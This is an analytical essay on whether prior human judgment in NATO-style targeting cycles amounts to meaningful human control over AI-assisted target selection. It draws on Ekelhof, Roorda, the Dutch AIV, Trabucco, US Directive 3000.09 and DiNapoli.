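# Prior human judgment and meaningful human control in AI-assisted targeting

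## How targets are chosen in a campaign, and where the demand for human control came from

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep more than nominal control over the use of force. The phrase entered arms control debates in 2013, when campaigners worried about weapons that might choose and attack targets by themselves, and governments and lawyers still disagree about what it requires. People now make the same demand of AI-assisted targeting, in which AI finds, ranks or describes targets and a person then approves them. How much control that person has depends partly on decisions other people made earlier in the campaign, sometimes months before anyone fired. Armed forces have written procedures for those decisions, and NATO publishes its own.

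### The six phases of the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the repeated sequence that leads from a commander's objectives, through the choice of targets and the attack, to an assessment of the results. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides it into six phases. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, by the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof (2018), notes that other doctrines count the phases differently but contain essentially the same steps. Ekelhof, who attended targeting courses and exercises and talked to more than fifty practitioners, adds that in practice the phases overlap and staffs move back and forth between them.

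Before the targeting cycle begins, the North Atlantic Council, where the governments of the member states are represented, sets the aims of the operation and approves its target sets. These are broad classes such as air defences, missiles, electric power or political leadership. The council does not normally pick individual buildings. Ekelhof describes its guidance as often very broad and vague, so officers have to work out a good deal themselves.

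The first of those officers is the commander of the joint task force, who runs the campaign. In phase one, called objectives and guidance, the commander turns the political aims into military objectives and sets limits on how forces may pursue them. This phase produces a targeting annex to the operation plan, which sets out, among other things, who may approve which attacks, how forces must establish a target's identity and which method they must use to estimate civilian harm.

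Intelligence analysts do most of the work in phase two, target development. They study an enemy system as a whole, such as an air-defence network, to find the parts it cannot function without. Ekelhof reports that this can take many months and may need outside expertise, because an attack on the wrong point of an oil refinery, for example, could start a large fire and permanently ruin the plant. The analysts then identify, locate and describe each candidate target, and intelligence staff check the accuracy of the supporting material.

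The next step is target validation, which checks that a proposed target serves the objectives and that forces may lawfully attack it. A board does this with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff, and the commander or a delegate chairs it. According to Ekelhof, the board asks questions such as whether the target fits the commander's intent, whether it is politically or culturally sensitive, and what follows if nobody attacks it. The board also has to consider whether the sources are accurate and credible. Facts about a target go out of date, and Ekelhof warns that forces that fail to recheck their intelligence may attack the wrong thing and break the law in doing so.

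Lists record how far a target has progressed, but they are not orders. Candidates that pass validation go onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if there are limits on when or how forces may attack them. A separate no-strike list holds places that law or policy protects.

In phase three, capabilities analysis, planners match each target with a means of affecting it, such as a bomb or something non-lethal. They work out the type and quantity of weapon needed, estimate the harm to nearby civilians, look for ways to reduce it, and draft a prioritized list of targets.

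Phase four is the commander's decision to approve the joint prioritised target list, which NATO defines as "a formal order to component commands to engage targets". The component commands are the air, land, maritime and special-operations headquarters under the task force. The list usually covers a fixed period, such as one cycle of air tasking orders. Sensitive targets are beyond the commander's authority and go to NATO's supreme commander in Europe or to the council. Any member state can also keep its own forces out of a particular attack. Under US doctrine, a team in the air operations centre drafts the list, the joint force commander approves it, and the centre builds the plan of air attacks from it.

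Phase five is mission planning and execution. The component commands repeat much of the earlier analysis in finer detail, issue orders to their units and carry out the attacks. Western forces commonly break an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means detecting something that may deserve attention. Staff then fix it by identifying it, working out its exact position and judging how long they have to act. They track it by keeping it under observation, to stay sure of its identity and learn the movements of civilians around it. In the "target" step, staff choose the weapon, confirm that the attack meets every restriction and obtain final approval. The unit then engages, and staff assess the result. NATO's 2021 edition adds an "exploit" step before "assess", for opportunities that an attack opens up, and treats the sequence as one of three that component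 commands may use.

Final approval therefore comes late, even for a target that a commander put on a list days earlier. Even after a superior approves an attack, NATO requires those who carry it out to apply the law to the facts they have and those they should reasonably have obtained, and to call it off if the target turns out not to be military.

In phase six, assessment, headquarters staff measure the damage from the attacks, track civilian casualties and recommend whether to attack again or take the target off the list. The commander uses the results to revise the objectives. Ekelhof points out that harm to civilians from air attacks may stay hidden until someone investigates on the ground.

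### Planned and dynamic targeting

The full sequence describes planned targeting, which NATO calls "deliberate" targeting. It deals with targets that staff already know about and have validated. Forces attack some of them at a scheduled time and hold others on call, meaning that the attack is prepared but its time is not set.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the current 24 hours. A target may already be on a list, or analysts may have started work on it but not finished. If it is unexpected, staff must develop, validate and rank it in the time that remains. They usually use the find-fix-track sequence for this. For the most urgent targets, separate rules specify in advance who may approve an attack. In NATO's sample table for time-sensitive targets, a component commander may approve an attack on a dangerous air-defence missile system,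 the task force commander decides on a loaded ballistic-missile launcher, and the supreme commander must approve an attack on the enemy's national leadership.

The phrase "a human approved the target" might mean months of study followed by a board meeting with lawyers present, or a few minutes of thought in an operations room. A campaign can also shift from the first to the second. Ekelhof describes how an alliance that begins a war with few prepared targets might use them up within days or weeks, and then mostly react to events.

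Rules of engagement, a force's orders on when and how it may use force, apply in both cases. The Nautilus Institute's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* defines them as the "circumstances and limitations" under which forces start or continue combat. They are often short numbered permissions and prohibitions. A sample rule in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations* authorises minimum force, short of deadly force, for a purpose that the commander fills in. NATO's council approves the rules for NATO operations. Rules of engagement may be stricter than the law of war but never looser.

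That law places three main duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack:

- Distinction: direct attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions in attack: do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians.

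### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Software can enter this process at almost any point, and where it enters matters a great deal. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action. The Phalanx gun on American warships is an old and limited example. In its automatic mode, it searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires at them. A decision-support system gives people information or recommendations but does not itself release a weapon. Militaries had such systems long before the current AI wave. Ekelhof mentions one program that calculates the likely effectiveness of a weapon and another that estimates collateral damage. NATO says collateral damage estimates should "aid and not replace the judgement" of the commander.

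Decision-support software and autonomous weapons can be technically similar. A 2011 British Ministry of Defence doctrine note described a hypothetical unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. In that role, the aircraft's software is decision support. The note called it "only a small technical step" for the aircraft to fire based on its own sensors. That step would make it an autonomous weapon, even if it still recognised targets in the same way.

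Most of the public argument has been about autonomous weapons. In AI-assisted targeting, the main concern is decision-support software, which falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because a person approves each target. Even a strict rule against autonomous weapons would not cover this software, though it may do much of the choosing. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel perform about 85 to 90 percent of targeting, and targets are largely selected during target development, well before anyone launches a weapon. Ekelhof concludes that the debate should turn from autonomous weapons to autonomous targeting, but does not treat the technology as bad in itself. Better information could give commanders more control than they have now, although they could lose an unacceptable amount of control if the technology is adopted carelessly.

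### Article 36 and "meaningful" control

The British doctrine note also helped to produce the phrase "meaningful human control", which people in the debate have used ever since. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36, a British NGO working on legal limits to weapons, found that promise hard to reconcile with the small technical step described in the note. Its *Killer Robots* (2013), published that April, called on the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and to spell out what that meant.

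The paper started with three requirements, which it did not present as a complete list. First, the operator and others responsible for planning the attack need enough information about the target area, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon. They also need to know why any specific object "has been suggested as a target", a phrase that fits a machine's recommendation at least as well as it fits an autonomous weapon. Second, a human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assess the information and those who execute the attack must be accountable.

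All three apply to the individual attack. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful once an autonomous system moves through multiple attacks that each need timely thought about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects. It also noted in the paper that some human will always have set the parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission, and that "that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". Two months later, in a House of Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister cited something close to this form of control, giving the assurance that a person is always involved in setting the parameters where defensive systems run in automatic mode.

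The word "meaningful" was also meant to exclude empty approval. Control had to be more than a person pressing a button "when instructed by a computer", as Article 36 (2015) put it in a later briefing. Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes (2016) based *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a paper for diplomats in Geneva, on two premises. The first is that force applied by a machine with no human control is unacceptable. The second, which applies directly to decision-support systems, is that a human who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without understanding, does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

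Roff and Moyes also say that humans must exercise control at the tactical level, over each individual attack, and that orders from the operational or strategic level cannot replace it. This is a demanding position when applied to NATO's targeting cycle, because the first four phases take place mostly at those higher levels. They want human control at those levels too, but do not consider it enough. They admit that their position has a weakness, because nobody has settled how far apart in space or time two strikes must be to count as separate attacks.

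Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, objects to the three requirements. She argues that the law already demands the information, that accountability comes after the event and does not affect how a system behaves, and that requiring a human action removes the advantage of an autonomous weapon. The last objection has little force against decision support, where a person approves the target anyway. The other two are harder to dismiss. Trabucco would look for control much earlier, in the design of a system and the planning of an operation. The US Defense Department avoids the phrase "meaningful human control" and refers to "appropriate" human judgment.

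Much of what people decide in a campaign is prior judgment, meaning human decisions made before an attack that shape it. On one view, human control in war has always worked this way, so AI-assisted targeting can be under human control too. Does that view leave meaningful human control too weak to rule anything out, or does it provide a baseline for measuring new systems?

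## The argument that control in war is always prior judgment

The prior-judgment argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In any campaign, people make most of the judgments that fix who and what forces attack before the attack begins.
2. Campaigns that work this way count as being under human control.
3. AI-assisted targeting also rests on prior judgments.
4. So AI-assisted targeting is under human control in the same sense.

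Most of the writers this argument draws on were writing about autonomous weapons, and not all of them would accept its conclusion as it stands. Ekelhof, one of the doubters, provides some of the best evidence for the first premise, including an account of a single bombing mission from the briefing room to the release of the bomb.

### A bombing run in cloud and rain

The account appears in *Autonomous weapons*, Ekelhof's 2018 post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The views are Ekelhof's own. In it, a pilot flies an F-16 to attack a military compound at night, under thick cloud and in heavy rain. The aircraft carries JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves by GPS. Staff have planned the attack and expect little harm to civilians, as long as the pilot keeps to the precautions they have set.

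Before take-off, the pilot receives a target package containing a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of collateral damage, the recommended number and type of weapons, the exact aim point and a weather forecast. The pilot then works through the steps of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, most of which leave the pilot very little to do.

To find the target, the pilot flies to the weapon's "envelope", the area from which the bomb can reach the compound. At the fix step, the pilot typically cannot confirm the target by eye in this weather and relies on the aircraft's systems, the bomb's guidance and headquarters' earlier validation. Tracking requires almost nothing of the pilot because the compound does not move.

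By the "target" step, intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already dealt with the legal questions and the risk to civilians. The pilot only has to load the coordinates into the aircraft, along with the course, angle and speed of impact. When the risk to civilians and friendly forces is low, the pilot often does not need to ask tactical command for permission to strike.

Once the aircraft is inside the envelope, the bomb's computer suggests the best moment for release and the pilot presses the switch, which aircrew call "pickling". The bomb then follows satellite signals to the coordinates. Afterwards, the pilot may be able to report little more than that the bomb hit, and others have to collect further information about the damage. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or make a legal assessment at any point in the mission.

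This is good evidence for premise 1, at least for planned attacks. Before the aircraft arrived, other people had decided what the compound was, whether forces could lawfully attack it and how much harm the bomb might do nearby. The example also undermines the common assumption that a weapon is under meaningful control if there is a person in the cockpit.

These conditions reduce the pilot's part, though. The target is fixed, planned and unlikely to have civilians close by. On a clear day, or against a vehicle, the pilot would have more to check. Ekelhof acknowledges that a pilot's part in legal compliance may be very different in dynamic targeting, but it is not necessarily larger. A crew may take off knowing only which area to patrol and when. When a target appears, the crew gets only the information it needs to attack effectively, and may not know what type of target it is. Someone else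 has still made the judgment, but perhaps only minutes before.

The example also does not show whether the earlier judgments were sound. If the analysts had picked the wrong building, this pilot would have had almost no chance of noticing.

Ekelhof leaves open whether the pilot exercises meaningful human control. One could argue that pressing a switch when a computer suggests it is not an informed decision, or equally that it is, because the pilot knows from the briefing what the target is and what the bomb should do to it. Ekelhof suspects this is the wrong question and would rather ask how the military organisation as a whole can keep control over its critical targeting decisions.

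### Distributed control

Ekelhof's alternative is distributed control, in which many people exercise control at different stages of the targeting cycle. On this account, there is no ultimate decision, such as pulling a trigger, that contains all the others. Some critical decisions, such as approving a target, may have no direct link to a weapon.

Ekelhof still sees a use for meaningful human control as a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, provided people apply it to the whole arrangement and not only to the operator and the weapon. The post describes the concept as not the only approach and "perhaps" not the most fitting one. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, the journal article that grew out of the same work, makes the same point without the "perhaps".

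Ekelhof's evidence for all this comes largely from interviews with practitioners. They came from several countries and included target specialists, operators, planners, intelligence officers, commanders and legal advisers. Little has been published about what aircrew do on such missions, so the F-16 account in particular depends on interviews. The Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned the research, the defence ministry cleared the material for release, and the interviewees remain anonymous.

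That is a sound basis for describing how Western forces intend to work, and an outsider would struggle to get a better one. It is weaker evidence of how they work in a war, under pressure and short of time. It also doesn't show how many missions resemble the F-16's.

Control can be distributed and still be inadequate. Ekelhof warns of an unacceptable loss of control and explains, in the longer article on NATO targeting, how AI could cause it. People and technologies form a chain in which earlier decisions limit later ones. If software selects which drone footage an analyst sees, or labels a figure in it as a combatant, the analyst still makes a judgment, but one that the software has already narrowed.

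Armed forces have strong reasons to accept that risk. When Ekelhof was writing, US analysts could process only 10 to 15 percent of their drone video, and a single video feed needed at least three technicians. The Pentagon set up Project Maven to apply AI to the problem. Ekelhof thought the analysis of whole enemy systems in phase two could be one of the next tasks to be automated. In the F-16 example, the pilot's ignorance was tolerable largely because people had done that early work. Ekelhof therefore supports premise 1 but would not accept the conclusion without knowing which parts of the work the software had taken over.

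### Roorda's central decision

Mark Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, had already given a similar account of planning, but Roorda does think there is a decisive moment. Roorda calls it the "central decision" and places it at the point after which people can no longer influence the direct violent effects.

That point depends on the weapon. For a sniper, it is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that its operators can reprogram in flight, it comes after launch, when reprogramming is no longer feasible. For a machine that searches an area for enemy tanks and attacks those it finds, it is the machine's launch, even though the machine may not release a munition until much later.

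Whoever makes the central decision has to ask whether the expected effects will meet the operational and legal requirements. According to Roorda, answering this requires knowing at least the present situation, how the weapon will work, how the situation might change before it takes effect, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the requirements are. A decision-maker who is not convinced should postpone the attack and go on planning, or cancel it. They can reduce the uncertainty in many ways, such as by choosing a smaller area, a shorter mission or a narrower class of target. On this view, a weapon does not need to tell a soldier from a civilian by itself, as long as people use it only where its limitations will not produce unlawful results.

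This is more demanding than premise 3 of the prior-judgment argument, because the person who made the earlier decision must have had good grounds for expecting an acceptable result. Roorda says the real question is how well that person assessed the implications. Roorda also notes that, paradoxically, a commander may want to restrict a sophisticated weapon more tightly than a simple one, because its responses are harder to understand.

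Under Roorda's test, the F-16 pilot makes the central decision, because releasing the bomb is the point of no return. This is awkward because Roorda describes the person at that point as the last one to verify that the effects will be lawful, while Ekelhof's pilot verifies almost nothing and trusts the people who did. The best defense of the test is probably that a pilot can know enough by having good reason to trust the planning. If so, a person who approves an AI-generated target might also rely on work they have not repeated. They would need comparably good reasons to trust the software, and Roorda's list includes the accuracy of the intelligence.

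Roorda allows one exception to the claim that people remain in control. If machines ran the entire targeting process, from formulating goals to deciding when and where to launch, people would no longer make the decisions. Roorda finds this idea very disturbing but very unrealistic.

### The Dutch "wider loop"

The Dutch government adopted much the same view as policy. In 2015 its ministers asked for advice from the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and a committee on public international law. Their joint report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), distinguishes a narrow loop, which covers the critical functions a weapon carries out by itself (selecting and engaging a particular target), from a wider loop, which is the whole targeting process.

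Israel's Harpy drone, for example, flies a search pattern over a designated area and attacks enemy radars that match its programmed criteria. Its operators know the type of target, the area and the length of the mission, but they are outside the narrow loop because they do not know which radar the drone will hit and cannot stop an attack after activation. The AIV nevertheless holds that people can have meaningful control over such weapons, because they decide the target type, area and time before launch. Since the decision to use force comes earlier, the commander who makes it needs a correspondingly thorough understanding of the risks.

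The advisers said that pressing a button when it lights up, with no other information, was "definitely" not meaningful human control. People also had to make informed decisions, with enough knowledge of the target, the weapon and its surroundings, and the weapon had to undergo realistic testing. In the advisers' view, if people could no longer predict how a weapon would behave, they would no longer have control, however much planning they had done.

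The foreign and defence ministers accepted this approach the following March in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert, 2016). They counted rules of engagement as part of the wider loop and rejected "fully autonomous" weapons, meaning weapons over which people lack meaningful control even in the wider loop. That sets a clear limit, but no such weapons existed, and the advisers thought it unlikely that any state would want one.

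In written questions recorded by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the GroenLinks party argued that the government should insist on control at least "on the loop", where a person supervises the weapon and can intervene. The government began its reply by distinguishing autonomous weapons, which are under meaningful human control if forces use them responsibly, from fully autonomous ones, which are not. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, later called the wider-loop approach overly permissive.

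The advisers' position also changed somewhat. In 2015 they saw no need for new legislation on meaningful human control and opposed a moratorium. In the AIV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), they called for a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons and better regulation of semi-autonomous ones.

Ekelhof, Roorda and the AIV are not independent sources. Ekelhof attended the advisers' meetings as an observer. Roorda thanked both Ekelhof and the law professor Terry Gill for their comments, and Gill was a member of the committee that prepared the 2015 report. NATO's published doctrine supports their shared account of how planning works, but there is no similar outside check on their shared view that planning amounts to control.

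### Designers and campaign planners

Trabucco takes the argument back further, to before the campaign begins. Her Modern War Institute article opens with an imagined strike. An armed drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place, predicts that they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds and asks its operators for permission to attack. With three seconds left, the operator is still thinking. The drone fires anyway, and six noncombatants die.

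Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control. Developers had shaped how the drone would behave, and a campaign planner had introduced it into the area and authorised it to strike in remote places. Those decisions plausibly affected the outcome more than anything the operator could have done in three seconds.

Trabucco has since developed the idea in three articles for the journal *International Law Studies*, one each on designers, commanders and operators. *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, a summary published by Just Security, gives examples of what each group decides. Designers choose the training data, and unrepresentative data may lead a system to misidentify targets systematically. They also design the screen, which can overload operators or bias their decisions. Commanders can limit a system to a certain area, period or category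 of target. Operators guide the system, watch it and stop it if necessary, though in some ways they have the least control of the three.

This approach explains why a system failed better than looking only at the operator does, but it does much less to show that a particular attack was under control. A designer who chose the training data two years ago judged what a certain kind of vehicle looks like, but knew nothing about the vehicle that someone is about to attack. Trabucco's earlier article explicitly does not claim that all the stages together amount to meaningful human control, and the later summary warns against assuming that control exists when in practice it may not. Trabucco wants states to specify who exercises judgment, where and when.

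### What AI-assisted targeting "rests on"

Premise 1 is too broad. Infantry under fire do not work from a joint prioritised target list. Roorda notes that units responding to an enemy attack do not need approval for each engagement, and the AIV cites a rifleman and a fighter pilot in aerial combat as examples of people who control their weapons continuously. "Any campaign" should be something like "the planned part of an air campaign". This narrower claim is enough for the argument, since much of the software is used in target development.

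Premise 2, that such campaigns count as under human control, has wide support. Ekelhof points out that governments and campaigners usually talk about *maintaining* human control, which assumes that people already have it. The AIV observes that people have used weapons without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target since the invention of the catapult. An author of early briefing papers on the concept, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, sees human control broadly, as the structures people create to manage the conduct of war.

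Someone could still reject the premise and conclude from the F-16 pilot's case that armed forces have been accepting too little control for years. Roff and Moyes's demand for control over each attack gives some support to that view. But they object to a person pressing "fire" on a computer's cue without understanding, and this pilot has read the target package. Rejecting the premise would also mean condemning a routine use of guided bombs, which few people in the debate have proposed.

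A more modest worry is that premise 2 moves from judgment to control without explanation. Even the AIV, which accepted that control could lie in the planning stage, wrote that meaningful human control always includes judgment "but the reverse is not true". The premise is plausible for the F-16 because particular people examined a particular compound under rules, and a commander approved it. Without judgments of that kind, there would be much less reason to call the mission controlled.

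This is why most of the dispute is about premise 3. Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes target selection as a gradual process in which staff apply one criterion after another to a large pool of candidates until they approve some for attack. Choosing a category of target and finding an actual member of that category are separate parts of this process. Sari argues that the legal duty to verify a target concerns the actual person or object, so nobody can complete it when switching on a weapon that will find its own targets. Sari treats decision-support systems separately from autonomous weapons, but the difference between choosing a category and identifying an individual target matters for both.

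Take a project that Ekelhof mentions, in which US intelligence agencies wanted software to find mobile missile launchers and flag them when they moved from a harmless to a threatening posture. Imagine that the software flags an object during a war and an officer approves an attack on it. To say that the attack "rests on" prior judgments could mean any of the following:

- People designed and trained the software, and a commander decided to use it.
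- People decided that missile launchers were legitimate targets, and under what conditions forces could attack them.
- People established that this object was a launcher, and that forces should attack it.

The statement about design and adoption is true of practically any system a military has bought. The statement about categories is true in most organised campaigns, and it describes the control the AIV finds in the Harpy. Only the statement about this particular object matches what happened with the compound. If premise 1 gets its support from cases like the F-16, and premise 3 is true only because someone approved a category or trained a model, then "prior judgments" changes meaning between the premises, and the conclusion that control exists "in the same sense" does not follow.

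Defenders of the argument can reasonably answer that analysts have long depended on machines to identify individual targets. The AIV gives the example of a pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft without seeing it, using information that sensors collected and computers processed. It would be odd to say that people lose control as soon as a program helps them find something. Software might even improve their judgments, because it can search video that nobody would otherwise watch and leave analysts more time to study what it finds.

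That answer works for some ways of using the software. The officer's staff might look at the images behind the flag, compare them with other intelligence and put the launcher through the usual validation. People would then have judged this particular object, with a machine's help, and premise 3 would be true in the sense the argument needs. But the officer might instead see only coordinates and a confidence score, and agree. In both cases a human approves the attack before the weapon is released, but in the second, nearly everything that people worked out for themselves was about missile launchers in general. Which of these happens at a headquarters depends on its procedures, how much time it has and how its staff respond to machine recommendations.

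The F-16 also had a computer, and the pilot followed its suggestion about when to release the bomb. That suggestion had no bearing on whether the compound was a military target, which intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander had already decided.

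## How judgment differs from control

The prior-judgment argument is an inference from judgment to control, but a person can have either without the other. Judgment means reaching a decision based on reasons, such as concluding from intelligence reports that a building is an ammunition store and that forces may lawfully attack it. Control means being able to make events follow that decision, and to change them if necessary.

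Neither judgment nor control guarantees a good result. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong position and two Rangers were hurt. Ramos had good reasons for the decision, the soldiers carried it out, and Ramos immediately took responsibility for it. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports, but believes that in close ground combat it should inform such decisions, not make them.

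### Four cases

A planner might study a warehouse for a week and approve an attack on it. While the aircraft is on its way, the planner can reach the crew by radio until they release the bomb. If a late report says that families have moved into the warehouse, the planner can call off the attack. This planner has both judgment and control. The control is useful only if someone passes on the report, because without it the planner could change the attack but would have no reason to.

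A landmine left in the ground after a war has ended is an example of judgment without control. The officers who had it laid may have judged well. Perhaps enemy troops had to cross that field, and the farmers had fled. The farmers have now come back, and the mine still works. Nobody can stop it without finding it and digging it up. The officers did have control on the day they chose the field and the type of mine, but the danger has long outlasted that control.

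People can lose control much faster than that. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes how the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017. Steering had shifted by accident from the helm to another station on the bridge. The confused crew were still making decisions as they tried to regain control, but the ship did not follow them and turned into the tanker's path. Ten sailors died.

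The third case is an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. No weapon fires unless the operator presses the button, so the operator can veto an attack and in a minimal sense has control. But the operator doesn't know what the target is or why anyone wants to attack it, and so exercises no judgment and has no grounds for a veto. Roff and Moyes have a point in refusing to call this control, because there is no reasoned decision for events to follow.

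Some real operators are close to this position. The US Army's C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. DiNapoli quotes a former operator who said that the person "just presses the button" to authorise the gun to track and destroy the projectile, with barely enough time to react. This is less worrying than it sounds because an object identified as an incoming mortar round almost always is one. It would be much more worrying if the light meant that a house belonged to a fighter.

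In the last case, a missile's guidance fails and it turns towards a village. People judged the attack they meant to make, but they exercise neither judgment nor control over what happens, because nobody decided to hit the village and nobody can stop the missile.

Landmines are a difficult case for the prior-judgment argument. All the human judgment comes before the explosion, and it may have been careful. If prior judgment were enough for control, an old mine would still be under control today. Anyone who finds that absurd has to add a condition to the argument, such as a limit on how old the judgment may be or a way for someone to call off the attack.

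### Why the United States says "judgment"

The United States nevertheless prefers the word "judgment". The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani find three arguments in every US intervention at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The first is that the law of war already requires human judgment where it matters most, in distinction, proportionality and precautions. The second is that a fixed standard of control would hamper forces against enemies who accept no such limit. The third is that people remain accountable throughout a weapon's life, and that too much attention to technical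 control over machines can obscure this. The US term "appropriate" is deliberately vague, because a gun defending a ship against drones may need less human input than a weapon circling over a city. In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

The wording reflects a view that people want a weapon to carry out the commander's intentions. Under the directive, testing must give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do this must stop or get further input from the operator. DiNapoli cites a 2024 US submission to the UN Secretary-General that similarly describes practical steps, at each stage of a weapon's design, development and use, that help it carry out what commanders and operators intend.

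This is a reasonable argument against equating control with manual control. The F-16 pilot would probably do worse guiding the bomb by eye through thick cloud, so less manual control can make the outcome match the pilot's decision more closely.

Besides carrying out intentions, control includes being able to change what happens when the facts turn out to be different from what was expected. The directive provides for some of this. Designers must give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating a system's functions, and the Department's ethical principles for AI call for the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Mako and Al-Thani read the policy as meaning that people must be able to intervene and override "when necessary". How much of that ability a given weapon needs again depends on what counts as "appropriate". Mako and Al-Thani also warn,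 citing the war in Gaza, that such flexible judgment can become nominal oversight when machines produce more targets than people can consider.

The directive does not apply to mines, but a landmine is a useful test of its wording. The officers who laid the mine exercised judgment, perhaps an appropriate level of it. But if the mine killed a farmer twenty years after the war, it would fail the rule that a weapon must operate within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, because no commander intended that death. That rule therefore limits weapons more than the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" does.

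The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. DiNapoli gives three examples from a US Army demonstration in 2020. The first gathers and processes data from many sources, the second recognises threats and generates their coordinates, and the third matches weapons to the targets. Together they cover much of the targeting cycle, but the directive governs none of them, as the Army lawyer Michael Meier pointed out. For AI-assisted targeting, this exclusion matters more than the choice between "judgment" and "control".

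The policy may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The review is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The deadline fell in early September, but by early December the Department does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2023 text. The Senate Armed Services Committee used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its draft of the annual defense bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

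Some American allies are more willing than the United States to use the word "control". According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British defence policy refers to meaningful human control achieved "through context-appropriate human involvement". But NATO's principles for AI, like the US ones, refer to judgment and care.

### DiNapoli's case for "control"

DiNapoli, a major and lawyer in the US Army, wants the Department to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for AI in targeting. The standard would cover the development and selection of targets as well as the attack, so it would close the gap in the directive. DiNapoli thinks the Department already applies a similar standard, though in a disjointed way, and that the United States has at times rejected "control" because it read the word too narrowly. For example, a 2018 US working paper repeatedly referred to "manual control".

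DiNapoli also wants officials to stop using the phrase "human in the loop", which means a person who takes part in a machine's decision. The phrase sets no minimum for what that person does, so it applies equally to someone who isn't paying attention and someone who corrects the machine's mistakes.

DiNapoli defines human control of a system as generally meaningful if a person can "understand and shape its outcomes". Understanding is close to what judgment needs, and shaping is close to control, so the definition requires both. People can exercise this control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors who watch the results and correct the system. The less they do in one of these roles, the more they must do in the others. DiNapoli does not require that anyone be able to intervene in an attack, since many countries already use defensive weapons that leave no time to intervene.

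DiNapoli illustrates this with an analogy of a father and his four-year-old. On a quiet path, he controls the child by telling her not to stray. At a busy road, he takes her hand. If another child comes along, he has to stay closer to the neighbour's child than to his own, because he hasn't spent years teaching that child to stop at the road. In DiNapoli's view, designing and testing an AI system is like those years of upbringing and makes close supervision less necessary later.

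The analogy suits a tested system under light supervision but is poor for one with no supervision, because the father stays on the path and can still shout. DiNapoli acknowledges that the International Committee of the Red Cross doubts whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control while a weapon is choosing targets.

DiNapoli's example of AI-assisted targeting raises a similar difficulty. An analyst asks an AI platform for the ten most important targets in an area, and shapes the answer by wording her request carefully. DiNapoli says that the analyst's control is an illusion if the platform's developers don't understand how it arrives at its answers, because the design is opaque or the testing was inadequate. That condition would rule out some software. But even if the developers do understand the platform, the analyst could pass on the list without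 finding out whether the third site is a command post or a clinic. DiNapoli does say that an operator needs real understanding and must not be a "reflexive red-button-pusher". However, good work in one role can make up for less in another, and DiNapoli doesn't specify a minimum amount of checking for an actual target.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more exact account in 2018. They built on an older idea from the philosophy of free will, that people control what they do when it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. They turned this into two conditions for meaningful human control over a machine:

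- Tracking: the system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances".
- Tracing: what the system does must be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" in at least one relevant person, who can then answer for it.

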